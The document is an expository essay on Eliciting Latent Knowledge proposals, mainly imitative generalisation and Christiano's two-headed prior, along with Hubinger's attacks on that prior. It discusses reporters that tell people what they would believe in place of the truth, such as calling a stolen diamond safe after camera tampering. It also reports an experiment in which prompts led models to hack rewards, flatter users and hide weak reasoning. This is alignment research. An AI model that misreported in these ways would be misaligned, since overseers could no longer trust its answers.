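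The stronger simulator still can't report anything that the human's net can't represent. Suppose the AI system that runs the vault finds a sequence of actions that corrupts the camera's memory through a transistor effect that no person understands. The predictor forecasts the false footage, so the direct translator reports the tampering. The simulator can't find the explanation in the human's net, however thoroughly it searches.

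One might object that an operator who carried out those actions would know something strange had happened. Christiano and colleagues reply that an operator who found the sequence would probably have done so by chance, and would be as surprised by the result as the observer. They admit that chance would not be the most likely explanation of such an improbable sequence. The real explanation might be worse, for example that another AI system had killed the operator and taken over the controls. But the reporter would never have seen anything so improbable in training, so it could plausibly keep answering as a surprised operator would.

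Teaching the operator more about the world would extend the human's net, and AI assistants might speed this up by proposing hypotheses and running experiments. The simulator would then do its inference in the extended net. For this to close the gap, people would have to learn everything the predictor had learned, using few resources compared with training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. They compare training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could plausibly take far more resources. This gap between what gradient descent finds and what people can learn led them to consider imitative generalisation.

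The stronger simulator's extra ability mostly requires more computation time. Christiano described a similar reporter that chooses the probabilities people can be expected to rate most highly, given the footage they will see. He judged it about as simple to specify as HumanAnswer, though possibly a little slower to run.

### How far each saving can grow

The direct translator saves description length because it doesn't have to specify how people reason, and it saves time because it doesn't have to repeat their inference. If h is the number of bits in the simulator's account of the human's net and τ is the number of bits in the translation, then

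saving in description length = h − τ ≤ h

Here h doesn't depend on the predictor, but τ can increase as the predictor becomes more detailed. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a reporter that has to count the people in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translation may be fairly short. It could become longer if the predictor represents molecules, then atoms, then fields, because each layer adds a step between the predictor's variables and the concept of a person. The physical world has a limited number of layers, but Christiano and colleagues expect that other differences between the two nets could also lengthen the translation. Once τ exceeds h, a penalty on size favours the simulator.

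The time saved has no such fixed limit. The translator can save at most the time that the simulator spends on inference in the human's net, but a simulator that does the best inference it can may use more time whenever more is available. A more powerful predictor also does more inference of its own, and the translator can reuse the results. Christiano considered computing time more promising than description length because the translator's advantage could grow with the size of the computers.

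A reader objected that description length should grow as well. If AI assistants keep teaching people more as computers improve, the simulator has to specify more and more human knowledge. Christiano partly agreed, and regarded the contrast between description length and computation as a matter of degree. But he thought there might be a limit to the complexity of what people can work out by doing science. The assistants would also probably share most of their parameters with the predictor, since training them separately would be expensive, so the predictor would already contain much of what they taught people. Developers, however, could use an enormous amount of computation on each training example, because they might need relatively few careful examples to rule out the bad reporters.

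More computing power helps the translator only if the training questions require difficult inferences that the predictor has already made. If the footage showed an encrypted message, a simulator might run for years without recovering the text. But the predictor might not have recovered it either, in which case the translator would have no decrypted text to read.

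## Imitative generalisation: letting a human judge the model's background knowledge

A network's inductive bias determines how it extends what it learned from easy questions to hard ones. Imitative generalisation leaves this step to people. Christiano proposed the method in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) explains a simplified version, based on work she did with him at OpenAI. She calls it a research proposal more than an algorithm, because many questions about it are still open.

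### Choosing notes that explain the data

Suppose a company has a large set D of past questions with known answers, such as several years of forecasts and their outcomes, and wants answers to a new set D′ of questions about the coming years. If D were small, a person could learn from it and answer a random sample of D′. The company could then train a network to imitate those answers and use it to answer the rest of D′. Neural networks are usually reliable when, as here, new questions come from the same pool as the training examples.

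Nobody can study billions of examples, so the method searches for a set of notes, z, that contains the lessons of D. A person who uses the notes takes them as given and looks at one example at a time. People make two kinds of judgment about each candidate z. They judge how plausible z is before seeing the data, and they judge how probable each known answer y to a question x would be if z were true. The search looks for

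z* = the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every pair (x, y) in D and P stands for the person's probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so notes lose points for being implausible and for making the known answers surprising.

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, explains that this sum comes from Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent given z, the probability of z after seeing all of D is proportional to P(z) multiplied by every P(y | x, z). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The search therefore finds the notes that the person would consider most probable after reading all of D.

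Christiano also wanted z to be able to express uncertainty. Notes on an epidemic might include the estimate that each patient infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. The first term then becomes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities in z depart from the person's prior. Barnes's appendix adds the divergence instead of subtracting it. This must be a slip, since a plus sign would reward notes for departing from the prior.

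The search requires far more judgments than people can make, so developers train one model to predict how plausible people will find a set of notes and another to predict how people will answer using those notes. People can compare two candidates more easily than they can state a probability, so the models learn mostly from comparisons. As the search reaches new notes, people judge some of them, and developers retrain both models on those judgments. Once the search finds z*, people use it to answer a sample of D′, and a final model learns to answer the rest as they would.

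### Huskies on snow

Barnes's introductory example uses photographs of dogs. The people who will label the new photographs know what dogs are but can't identify every breed. They have a labelled set D, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and an unlabelled set D′, in which some huskies are on grass.

An ordinary network trained on D could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit D perfectly, and the network's inductive bias doesn't clearly favour the first. If it learns the second, it will mislabel the huskies on grass.

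In imitative generalisation, both rules are candidate notes. People find it much more plausible that a breed name refers to the dog than to the ground under it, so the first rule has the higher prior. The following figures are invented. Logarithms are to base 2, and D contains 1,000 photographs. With either rule, a person can give each correct label a probability of 0.9.

| Notes | Log prior | Log probability of the labels | Total | Label for a husky on grass |
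|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −20 | −152 | −172 | Husky |
| A photograph with a white lower half shows a husky | −60 | −152 | −212 | Some other breed |

The first rule scores best, by 40 bits. People then read the notes containing that rule and correctly label a photograph of a husky on grass. The final model is trained on labels like this one, so it does not have to extrapolate to photographs without snow.

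The prior's advantage stays at 40 bits however large D becomes, while a difference in fit grows with every photograph. If the snow rule let people give each label a probability of 0.95, perhaps because some of the dogs are hard to see, it would gain 78 bits over the 1,000 photographs, enough to outweigh the prior's advantage. Better notes could recover those bits by describing the regularity correctly, for example by saying that huskies look like wolves and that most of those in this collection were photographed on snow. A person with these notes would take account of snow when labelling D and ignore its absence when labelling a photograph taken on a lawn. The prior therefore protects against a misleading rule most reliably when the search can also find an accurate description of why the rule works.

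Barnes acknowledges that nobody needs this method for dog breeds, because guides to them already exist. The method is meant for regularities that people couldn't work out from the data. It also assumes that models can learn to imitate people accurately when they have plenty of examples. If they can't, the models' limitations will affect the answers too.

### An imitator with better information

In the SmartVault example, D could be a large collection of action sequences and the footage that followed each one. Good notes would have to explain the footage, including cases where the actions corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in the transistors. A person with notes on this effect could recognise it in a new plan and answer that the camera will show a false picture. The final model imitates this person. It is still a human simulator, but its answers match the direct translator's to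 the extent that the notes give the human the predictor's knowledge.

The method also stops the network's inductive bias from determining the translation. The notes are selected based on how plausible people find them, and people then apply them to the hard questions.

A reader of Barnes's post asked how imitative generalisation differs from training a system to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing in that scheme makes the explanation match the reasoning that produced the prediction. A system could recognise huskies by the snow and write a convincing paragraph about their fur. In imitative generalisation, the notes are scored by how well people predict with them, so notes about fur score well only if fur helps people identify the breed.

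Another reader worried that the model of the person's answers might learn facts about D, so that the predictions would depend on information missing from the notes. Christiano answered that this model is trained to match what a person would say given z, not the labels in D. Storing facts that the person doesn't have would therefore not improve its training performance.

People may still need AI help to use the notes, through methods such as debate or amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and delegates them to models trained to imitate a person doing the same. One commenter suspected that these methods provided all the safety and that the notes only made them more efficient. The reply was that some questions can be answered only with knowledge gathered from an entire dataset.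 Without the notes, the developers would have to search the dataset again for each such question, distrust the answer or hope it was right. Debate alone might need arguments as long as the whole training set to match debate with notes.

### Notes that are too long to read

Barnes considers the form of z the central difficulty, because z has to hold everything a network could learn, be easy to search for, and still make sense to a person. Text is the obvious choice, but a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be enormous. A search over texts also has no gradient to follow. Most seriously, some knowledge may be hard to put into words efficiently. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it's much less clear what would help someone use notes on how proteins fold.

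Christiano first proposed to deal with the length of the notes, z, by having another model produce them on request. Even if z were trillions of words long, this model could output any particular word. He preferred a more structured version, in which a complex object refers to slightly simpler ones, and those to simpler ones still, until a person can read the pieces. Two debaters could then argue about a question by citing only the few passages that bear on it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering questions with a few hours to consult Wikipedia, and describes it as a reasonable hope for making predictions, since any one question should require only a small part of z.

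About a year later, Christiano had largely moved away from this idea. He thought z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. He also set aside the problem of short reading time and considered the case where people could study z at length, even if it was as large as the network.

Barnes describes notes of this kind, where z is a neural network with written annotations such as "this neuron detects dog ears". The search adjusts the network and the annotations together. People judge whether the combination is plausible, then use it to make predictions. Barnes compares them to a blind person labelling photographs. With only text, this person would have to compute the edges of shapes pixel by pixel, but a network with labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats could handle the low-level vision and leave the person to reason about the results.

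Imitative generalisation resembles Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without running the network. Imitative generalisation would search directly for a network that people can understand, instead of trying to understand an ordinary one afterwards. Both require an understandable version of the network's knowledge to exist, and there is no proof in either proposal that one does. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if z ends up being the network's weights, imitative generalisation may become a version of Microscope AI. It also quotes Barnes saying in a podcast interview that the direction seemed right to her, but that nobody had anything in mind that "actually seems like it would work".

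### A partial test with readable prompts

A brief search found no implementation of imitative generalisation. The nearest experiment it found is in Biddulph and Carroll's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (revised June 2026). A commenter on their work noted big similarities to imitative generalisation and did not know of any empirical work on the method itself.

Biddulph and Carroll kept a language model's weights fixed and improved its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before a task, so whatever the system learns has to appear in text. Their optimiser, GEPA, shows a second language model some examples, the first model's responses and the rewards they earned. The second model proposes a better prompt, and the process repeats with the best prompts so far.

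They used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In another, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Some had a history of trusting AI advice uncritically, and the reward favoured agreeing with them. In the third, a model built chains of words and criticised its own work, and could score better by concealing weak links.

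A large majority of the prompts that produced frequent cheating described the cheating. At similar rates of cheating, models trained by reinforcement learning, which changes their weights, mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. One prompt for the second task told the model to look through a user's history, then debunk the claims of sceptics and validate those of believers. When a language model deleted the instructions to cheat from the prompts, cheating generally fell and performance on the intended task improved.

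These results support the idea that a search can put learned strategies into a form people can read and correct. They also illustrate the drawback Barnes feared, because in two of the three tasks no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some cheating survived the editing because harmless-looking phrases left in the prompt still encouraged it. If the model already cheated without any instructions, it could keep cheating under a prompt that never mentioned it.

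The experiment differs from imitative generalisation in two important ways. First, the text is followed by a language model, so phrases can affect it in ways that no human reader would notice. In imitative generalisation, the text has to help a person, and a phrase that affected only the model of that person would be an error to correct with more human answers. Second, GEPA has no term for how plausible people find the prompt. It rewards the prompt for how well it works, and the prompt is inspected only afterwards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares reward hacking through weights, through selection among outputs and through prompts, likewise does not assume that the known guarantees for selection also apply to edited prompts.

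### The probability of the notes as a whole

The first term of the formula requires people to assign a probability to z as a whole. They might manage this for a page of notes, but if z is very large, they can examine only a few statements at a time, so they need a way to combine their judgments of the parts.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual statements works only if they are independent. A thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent certain, have a probability of about 0.00004 of all being true, which gives z a penalty of about 14.5 bits. If the thousand statements are paraphrases of one another, the probability is still about 0.99 and the penalty is about 0.015 bits. A search that treated paraphrases as independent would choose between notes largely by how repetitive they were.

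In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argues that grouping the paraphrases together doesn't solve the problem. Irving starts with four ways of saying that a husky looks like a wolf, and the statement that tomatoes are usually red. If each has a probability of 0.9, any combination of the husky statements also has a probability of about 0.9, and adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. However, a network that generates statements can usually move from one to another in small steps, so there may be a long series of statements between the huskies and the tomatoes, each closely related to the next, with no obvious boundary between groups.

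Irving hoped that the probability of z might still be computable from judgments about small groups of statements, say two or three at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this isn't possible in general. Suppose the three statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with the same probability. If the third statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Someone who knew only the probabilities of pairs could not tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

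Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought ordinary debate might be enough. One debater claims that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The opponent accepts the first figure but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single sentence, which they then debate as usual. Irving objected that this seemed to assume that judgments about one or two statements at a time determine the probability of z. Shah replied that the last step requires the probability of a sentence given all the rest of z. A person couldn't judge this immediately, but the debaters could quote from the rest of z as they would quote from a reference work in any other debate. Irving answered that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like, which was some evidence that a workable procedure may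 not exist or may take work to find.

They did not settle the question. Irving thought approximate rules might be good enough if researchers understood how the rules fail and left a sufficient margin. He compared this to computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers but can have a proven limit on the error that no adversary, however intelligent, can exceed. Nobody has proved such a limit for judgments about z, and Irving was not sure the method works.

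He did come to think that evaluating z as a whole would add something to debate. His example, from the economist Tyler Cowen, is that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and a higher minimum wage only if supply is inelastic. A system could recommend both policies in separate debates without contradicting itself in either. A procedure that estimated the joint probability of all the system's claims could detect the conflict.

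Even with a good way to combine judgments, people may have poor priors, which is partly why science exists. A commenter on Barnes's post replied that developers have no better source of priors than the considered judgment of people with AI assistance, and that if those people trust a network's prior more than their own, they can adopt it. This rule is reasonable for people who know when the network's prior is better. It helps less with choosing between translations, where the network's preference is in doubt.

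### Notes about the labeller

The notes could also contain a human simulator. If people labelled D and made predictable mistakes, the notes that fit best would describe those mistakes. The statement "annotators call any grey dog on snow a husky" might be true and quite plausible, so people would not assign it a low prior probability. This does little harm if the notes are in plain text, because a person reading them can still distinguish what an annotator would write from what the dog is, and can answer whichever question the developers ask. If the labels in D come from instruments, such as the footage in the vault, notes about annotators would not improve the fit unless annotators affect what the instruments record.

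An annotated network is more dangerous, because the annotation may be wrong. Barnes points out that if a snow detector were annotated "husky detector", people would predict the labels in D just as well. In the same way, the annotation "the diamond is in the vault" could be attached to a circuit that computes whether a person watching the footage would believe the diamond is there. That belief matches the truth whenever nobody has fooled the camera. If someone has, people using the annotated network would report a stolen diamond as safe, and the final model would learn to imitate them.

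Barnes responds that people also judge whether the annotations fit the network's structure. If they saw snow alone activate the "husky detector", with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would find the annotation implausible. Similarly, a circuit for the diamond should depend on the object in the vault and not only on the pixels in the forecast. People would have to understand the circuits well enough to trace these connections, and Barnes is unsure what kind of annotations could make that possible.

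The final model can fail even if the notes are good. Imitating people on a random sample of D′ ensures good answers on average, but not on every question. A commenter on Christiano's proposal imagined a model that answers N questions in training and 10N in use, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that rare failures need a separate remedy. He still considered good answers on average to be progress, because developers who can't tell good answers from bad ones can't otherwise get even that.

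### Adopting the predictor's own model

Christiano and colleagues consider what imitative generalisation would achieve if all these practical problems were solved. In their Bayes-net version, the notes are changes to the human's net. The search uses about as much computation as training the predictor did, and it looks for the change that lets people make the best predictions. People then use the improved net to operate the vault and label what happens.

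This would defeat the reporter that does the best inference it can in a net people built through ordinary science. A direct search for the best net doesn't have to follow the steps of science, so the resulting labels could cover tampering that no scientist had understood. A reporter confined to the older net would get those cases wrong.

Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add variables for things like transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" with their usual meanings. Their counterexample is an ontology mismatch, in which the best net describes the world in entirely different terms and discards the familiar variables. People who adopted it could predict the footage extremely well but would have no variable to consult when asked about the diamond. A human prior might penalise such an unfamiliar net, but rejecting it would mean accepting worse predictions, and the researchers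 want a method that predicts as well as the original predictor.

They think people might still manage. They imagine aliens who simulate our universe and give us the program, a computer to run it on, and software that turns its state into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules ourselves, but by running it we might learn within a few years which parts correspond to ordinary objects. Once someone found the right correspondence, it might be obviously right.

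Christiano and colleagues want an account of how people would recognise this correspondence in any net, but don't have one. Without it, people would still need a reporter to translate a net that predicts well, and a naive search for a reporter could again return a human simulator. They conclude that even if imitative generalisation, debate and amplification all work as intended, better training data will not be enough, and developers will also need a penalty or an inductive bias that favours the direct translator. Christiano had moved towards this approach earlier in 2021, when he decided to keep the translation inside the network.

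## A two-headed model in which honest answers pay for themselves

Once the translation is part of the network, the network's prior determines whether it translates or imitates. The simplest way to shape that prior is to penalise description length. Christiano used illustrative figures in *a problem and three ideas* to explain why this penalty alone could favour imitation.

Suppose the world-model takes N bits to specify, where N is a trillion. To answer questions, the network also needs a head, an output branch that turns what the network has worked out into words. An honest head (a direct translator) takes 10,000 bits. An imitating head (a human simulator) takes only 1,000, because it can reuse the world-model's description of people. The honest network therefore takes N + 10,000 bits and the imitating network N + 1,000. If both fit the labels, the penalty makes the imitating network 2^9,000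 times as probable.

Christiano thought the honest network was penalized for describing language twice, once in its description of people and again in its head. He wanted to describe language first and then penalize the description of people less, because people's answers have to be consistent with the language already described.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on this idea with Christiano, asked in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) whether a plain length penalty has the problem. He found it very plausible that an honest head could reuse what the world-model contains about language, which would remove its disadvantage. But he described two cases where this would fail. The world-model might represent people as collections of neurons, with no part that a head could easily read as a dictionary. Or it might contain a procedure for human language that includes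 human mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that procedure would be to copy the mistakes too, so the supposedly honest head would answer as a person would. Hubinger assumed for the rest of his analysis that the penalty alone was not enough.

### Drawing a network in two stages

Christiano's alternative gives the network both heads. They share the world-model and differ only in how they extract an answer from it. He defined the new prior as a procedure for drawing such a network at random:

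1. Draw both heads and part of the world-model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world-model, including the people. If the two heads disagree about the training questions, discard this part and draw it again until they agree.

This procedure only defines how probable each network is before training, and nobody would run it on a real network. The training algorithm then has to find a network that is probable under this definition and fits the labels.

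Statisticians call this repeated drawing "rejection sampling." An example with invented probabilities shows how it helps the honest head. Suppose the first stage produces two imitating heads with probability 1/10, and one honest head and one imitating head with probability 1/100. In either case, the second stage draws the correct description of people with probability 1/50.

Two imitating heads look up the same forecast, so they agree whatever the people in the world-model are like, and the second stage never has to redraw. The probability of getting two imitating heads and a correct description of people is therefore 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500. An honest head and an imitating head agree only if the people in the world-model use words correctly. If one in ten random descriptions of people meets this condition, the procedure discards the other nine, which raises the probability of the correct description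 from 1/50 to 1/5. The probability of getting one honest head, one imitating head and a correct description is then 1/100 × 1/5, which is also 1/500.

More generally, write a for what the first stage draws, b for what the second stage draws, and G for agreement between the heads. For any b that passes the test,

new probability of (a, b) = p(a) × p(b | a) / p(G | a)

For a given a, the division increases the probability of the passing combinations more when agreement is rarer. The network's description length falls by log₂(1/p(G | a)) bits.

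### The sum in bits

Christiano did the same calculation with his own figures. Specifying half of the world-model and both heads in the first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. Without the agreement condition, the other half would take another N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000, which is more than the honest network alone would take.

The saving depends on how rarely a random description of people makes the heads agree. An honest head drawn at random has a probability of 2^−10,000 of using language correctly, since it takes 10,000 bits to specify. Christiano supposed that people drawn at random would use language correctly about as rarely. If the training questions are varied enough to test nearly all of ordinary usage, agreement then saves 10,000 bits:

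(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the length of the imitating network. The 10,000 bits that specify the honest head come back as a shorter description of people.

A reader of *a problem and three ideas* thought the saving should be only 9,000 bits, the difference between the lengths of the two heads, for a total of N + 2,000. Christiano replied that the length of the imitating head is irrelevant, because the saving depends on how often a randomly drawn person says the right thing, not on the 1,000 bits that head needs to find what a person says. His answer is correct if, as he assumes, random people are no more likely than random heads to use language correctly.

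Christiano thought that premise could fail for a world-model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until language evolves and its users take over the world. Most of the people it produced would use language competently, so their agreement with an honest head would be less surprising and save fewer bits. He thought such cases would cause no trouble if developers combined the method with amplification, but he didn't work this out.

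The first stage doesn't need to include any of the world-model for the total to come out the same. If it specifies only the heads, the total is 11,000 + (N − 10,000), which is again N + 1,000. The description of people must come in the second stage, where the agreement condition can shorten it.

Christiano considered whether an ordinary length penalty could produce this saving without a special prior. A network could store only what the first stage specifies and reconstruct the rest from the agreement condition. But it would be far too slow, because it would have to solve a hard search problem every time it answered a question. His method performs the search during training, so the finished network already has all its parameters.

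### The objective for a neural network

Neural networks have lists of numerical parameters instead of programs measured in bits. *a problem and three ideas* therefore treats gradient descent as fitting the data while paying for the squared distance between the final parameters and their starting values. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters, θ₁ the parameters after the first stage and θ₂ the final ones. L(θ₂) is the log probability that one of the heads gives to the labels, so in this section a higher L is better. C(θ₂) is the average disagreement between the two heads on the training questions. Up to a constant, the quantity to maximise is

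L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−|θ − θ₁|² − λC(θ)) dθ

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| L(θ₂) | Rewards the final network for predicting the labels |
| −\|θ₁ − θ₀\|² | Charges for what the first stage specifies |
| −\|θ₂ − θ₁\|² | Charges for what the second stage adds |
| −λC(θ₂) | Charges for disagreement between the heads, with a large weight λ |
| −log ∫ … dθ | Gives back the saving, which is larger when fewer networks near θ₁ have heads that agree |

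The integral plays the same role as p(G | a) in rejection sampling. It sums over all completions of θ₁, giving most weight to those that stay close to θ₁ and make the heads agree. If nearly all nearby completions fail to make the heads agree, the integral is small and its negative logarithm is large. Two identical heads always agree, so C is zero everywhere and the network gets no discount.

One reader asked how squared distances could be added to log probabilities. Another explained that a squared distance is, apart from scale and a constant, the log probability of the parameters under a Gaussian prior. The formula therefore assumes this prior, which penalizes moving a parameter equally in either direction.

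Computing the integral exactly would mean running a new optimisation for every θ₁ considered in training. Christiano was fairly optimistic about avoiding this, because the best completion should change only slowly as θ₁ changes. An algorithm could alternate between small updates to θ₁ and small updates to θ₂. Generative adversarial networks already do this with a network that learns to produce realistic images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones, instead of retraining the discriminator from scratch each time. Christiano thought it might almost be enough to update θ₂ by ordinary gradient descent and choose each update to θ₁ to minimise C(new θ₂) − C(old θ₂).

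### Why agreement can only produce a tie

A reader asked why the two heads wouldn't become identical. Christiano's figures allow this. Two copies of the imitating head take 1,000 bits in total, and their agreement saves no bits, so the whole network takes N + 1,000 bits, the same as a network with one honest and one imitating head.

A network can always satisfy the agreement condition by copying one head into the other. Even if developers blocked direct copying, Christiano expected gradient descent to find a way around this, for instance by building a copy of the honest head inside the world-model. Agreement can therefore never save more bits than it takes to specify the honest head. He concluded that the method could remove the prior's preference for imitation but couldn't create a preference for honesty.

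To break the tie, he proposed labelling the data in two ways. In the simple process, a person in the scene answers questions about what is happening. In the complex process, the developers collect camera footage, answers from many people and other records, then do their best to find the right answer with help from AI systems.

The small dataset contains only questions that the simple process answers correctly. The large dataset adds perhaps a tenth as many questions where the complex process has found a mistake in the simple one's answer. Some of the added questions can be hypothetical. For example, a generative model could write a scene in which someone blackmails the person who answers the questions, and the developers could label it carefully. The two heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but one of them also has to predict the labels in the large dataset.

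The newsletter summary describes a slower method with the same purpose. Developers train a network on the simple labels, then test it on questions where the simple process goes wrong. If the network reproduces the mistakes, they discard it and start again. A network that passes without having been trained on any such questions has probably learned something other than the simple process. The two-headed objective is meant to change the prior so that training finds such a network without all the restarts.

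Christiano supposed that a head could follow one of three rules: answer honestly (10,000 bits), predict the simple process (1,000 bits), or predict the complex process (2,000 bits). He worked out how many bits each combination of heads would take.

| Head that predicts the large dataset | Other head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
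| Honest | Imitates the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, he hoped | Above N + 1,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
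| Imitates the simple process | Any | – | – | Fails on the large dataset |

The simplest combination that fits the labels has an honest head for the large dataset and a head that imitates the simple process. Developers would also know which head to use, because they choose which one has to predict the large dataset.

This result depends on what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions":

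- All three rules agree on the small dataset. The honest rule and the complex process also agree on the whole of the large dataset, while the simple process gets some of it wrong.
- Imitating the complex process takes more bits than imitating the simple one.
- The small dataset is varied enough for agreement on it to recover all 10,000 bits of the honest head.
- Agreement between the two imitating rules on the small dataset is not very surprising, with a probability of at least 2^−1,000.

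Christiano based the assumption about length mainly on the AI assistants in the complex process. A network can't easily contain a model of another network as large as itself, so predicting what several such assistants would conclude should require extra machinery. He worried that imitating the simple process efficiently might require similar machinery, which would shrink the difference in length. He thought the assumption about the two imitating rules might also be shaky. But the complex process usually defers to the simple one, so learning that they agree should reveal little about how people use language.

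The honest combination leads by only 1,000 bits, and nobody has measured how many bits agreement recovers. If agreement recovered 9,000 bits instead of 10,000, the honest combination's total would rise to N + 2,000 and tie with two heads that both imitate the complex process.

Christiano also said the labels from the two processes must match exactly on the small dataset, which he expected to achieve by training only on confident comparisons between answers. That is difficult when a question has more than one reasonable answer. In one reader's example, a model might say that no one entered a data centre when an authorised employee did, which could be the right answer if the question was about a break-in.

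A reader of Hubinger's post raised a broader version of the objection. An honest answer to an open question depends on which of many true statements the questioner would find useful, so an honest head would have to know a great deal about people's values. Christiano replied that the heads didn't need to match word for word, and that it might be enough for the imitating head to judge the honest head's answer plausible. For open questions, two AI systems could debate which answer is best, with the honest head settling points of fact. Hubinger hoped that a network that had learned to answer narrow questions honestly would do the same for open ones. The reader was not convinced that training on facts would teach a network which facts to mention.

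### What Hubinger's analysis allows an attacker to do

Hubinger tested only the part of the method meant to produce a tie. He assumed perfect labels and played out a contest between a defender and an attacker, much like the one between builder and breaker. The attacker wins by describing a network that fits the labels and is more probable than the honest one under the defender's prior.

In his version, the network first produces a set of basic claims about a scene, then deduces further statements from them. The honest head converts a question into a logical statement and searches the deductions for the answer. The imitating head treats the question as a string of characters and searches for a deduction of the form "the human answers this question with these words". The first stage contains both heads and a world-model that lacks a human model, which is a description of how people think and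 behave. The second stage adds the human model.

Write K for the number of bits something takes to specify, and h* for the shortest human model with which the two heads agree. At least a fraction 2^−K(h*) of randomly drawn human models must make the heads agree, because h* itself comes up that often. The saving is therefore at most K(h*) bits, and the honest network can match the imitating one only if

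K(honest head) ≤ K(h*)

Hubinger usually treated the saving as equal to K(h*). Christiano conjectured that this estimate is never off by more than a constant factor. Hubinger did not find this conjecture very comforting, since nobody had proved it or estimated the factor.

To describe the attacks, Hubinger replaced the pair of heads with an output head, which answers questions, and a check head, which determines whether the second stage has passed. In the honest network, the check head compares honest and imitated answers, but the prior allows a network to use any check on its own second stage. The bits that specify the check add to the network's complexity, and the network then gets a discount for passing. Imitating networks can therefore also get the discount that was meant for honest ones.

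### Bit-splitting

A network's parameters aren't marked to show which of them describe people and belong in the second stage. The honest network needs the human model in the second stage and nearly everything else in the first. If specifying that division takes extra bits, they count against the honest network, while an imitating network can avoid them by leaving the second stage empty.

The division between the stages matters because the discount depends only on what the first stage contains. If the first stage fixed the whole world-model and the second drew the heads, the discount would be the same for any heads, and the honest head would keep its full disadvantage of 9,000 bits.

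Christiano's formula doesn't lead to the division he wanted either. Moving a parameter by a distance d in one stage adds d² to the penalty, but moving it by d/2 in each stage adds a total of d²/2. The squared distance therefore encourages splitting each parameter's change equally between the two stages. Christiano acknowledged this in a comment beneath *a problem and three ideas*, and thought the argument fitted a penalty on the absolute distance better. With that penalty, the total is d however the change is divided.

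Hubinger pointed out that nobody knows which of these penalties real networks behave more like. He proposed fixing this with an architecture in which both parts can grow as large as they need and the penalty rises in proportion to their size. He thought this would be fairly easy to build, but considered the problem unsolved.

### Composition

An imitating network could reduce its complexity penalty by checking that its world-model doesn't contradict itself. Hubinger described a network that draws its entire world-model in the second stage and accepts it only if the deductions are logically consistent. Few random world-models would pass this check, so the reduction could be large.

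The defender can add the same check to the honest network, which then requires both consistency and agreement between the heads. The trouble is that the two savings may overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that consistency alone saves 50,000 bits and agreement alone saves 10,000, but the two together save only 57,000, because a consistent world-model is already more likely to contain people who use words correctly. Ignoring the bits needed to specify the checks themselves, the totals are

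imitating network: N + 1,000 − 50,000 = N − 49,000

honest network: N + 11,000 − 57,000 = N − 46,000

Agreement now adds only 7,000 bits of savings, while the honest head still costs 10,000, so the imitating network wins by 3,000.

Part of the difficulty is that the honest head is drawn before the consistency check. If it were drawn afterwards, it could also use whatever consistency implies about language, and might take fewer than 10,000 bits to specify. Hubinger suggested a prior with as many rounds of drawing and checking as a network needs, so that consistency could come first and agreement later. He hadn't worked out the details. He thought the change might not solve the whole problem and could be extremely difficult to implement in machine learning.

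### Dataset conditioning

An imitating network could check whether its world-model predicts the second half of each training video from the first half. To pass, the world-model would have to contain most of what the videos reveal about the world, probably including how people talk. Once that check had accounted for language, agreement between the heads would save almost nothing.

This attack is possible because the prior includes a check of the heads on the training data. The check can refer to the videos without having to include a description of them, so information about the data enters the prior before the network has learned anything.

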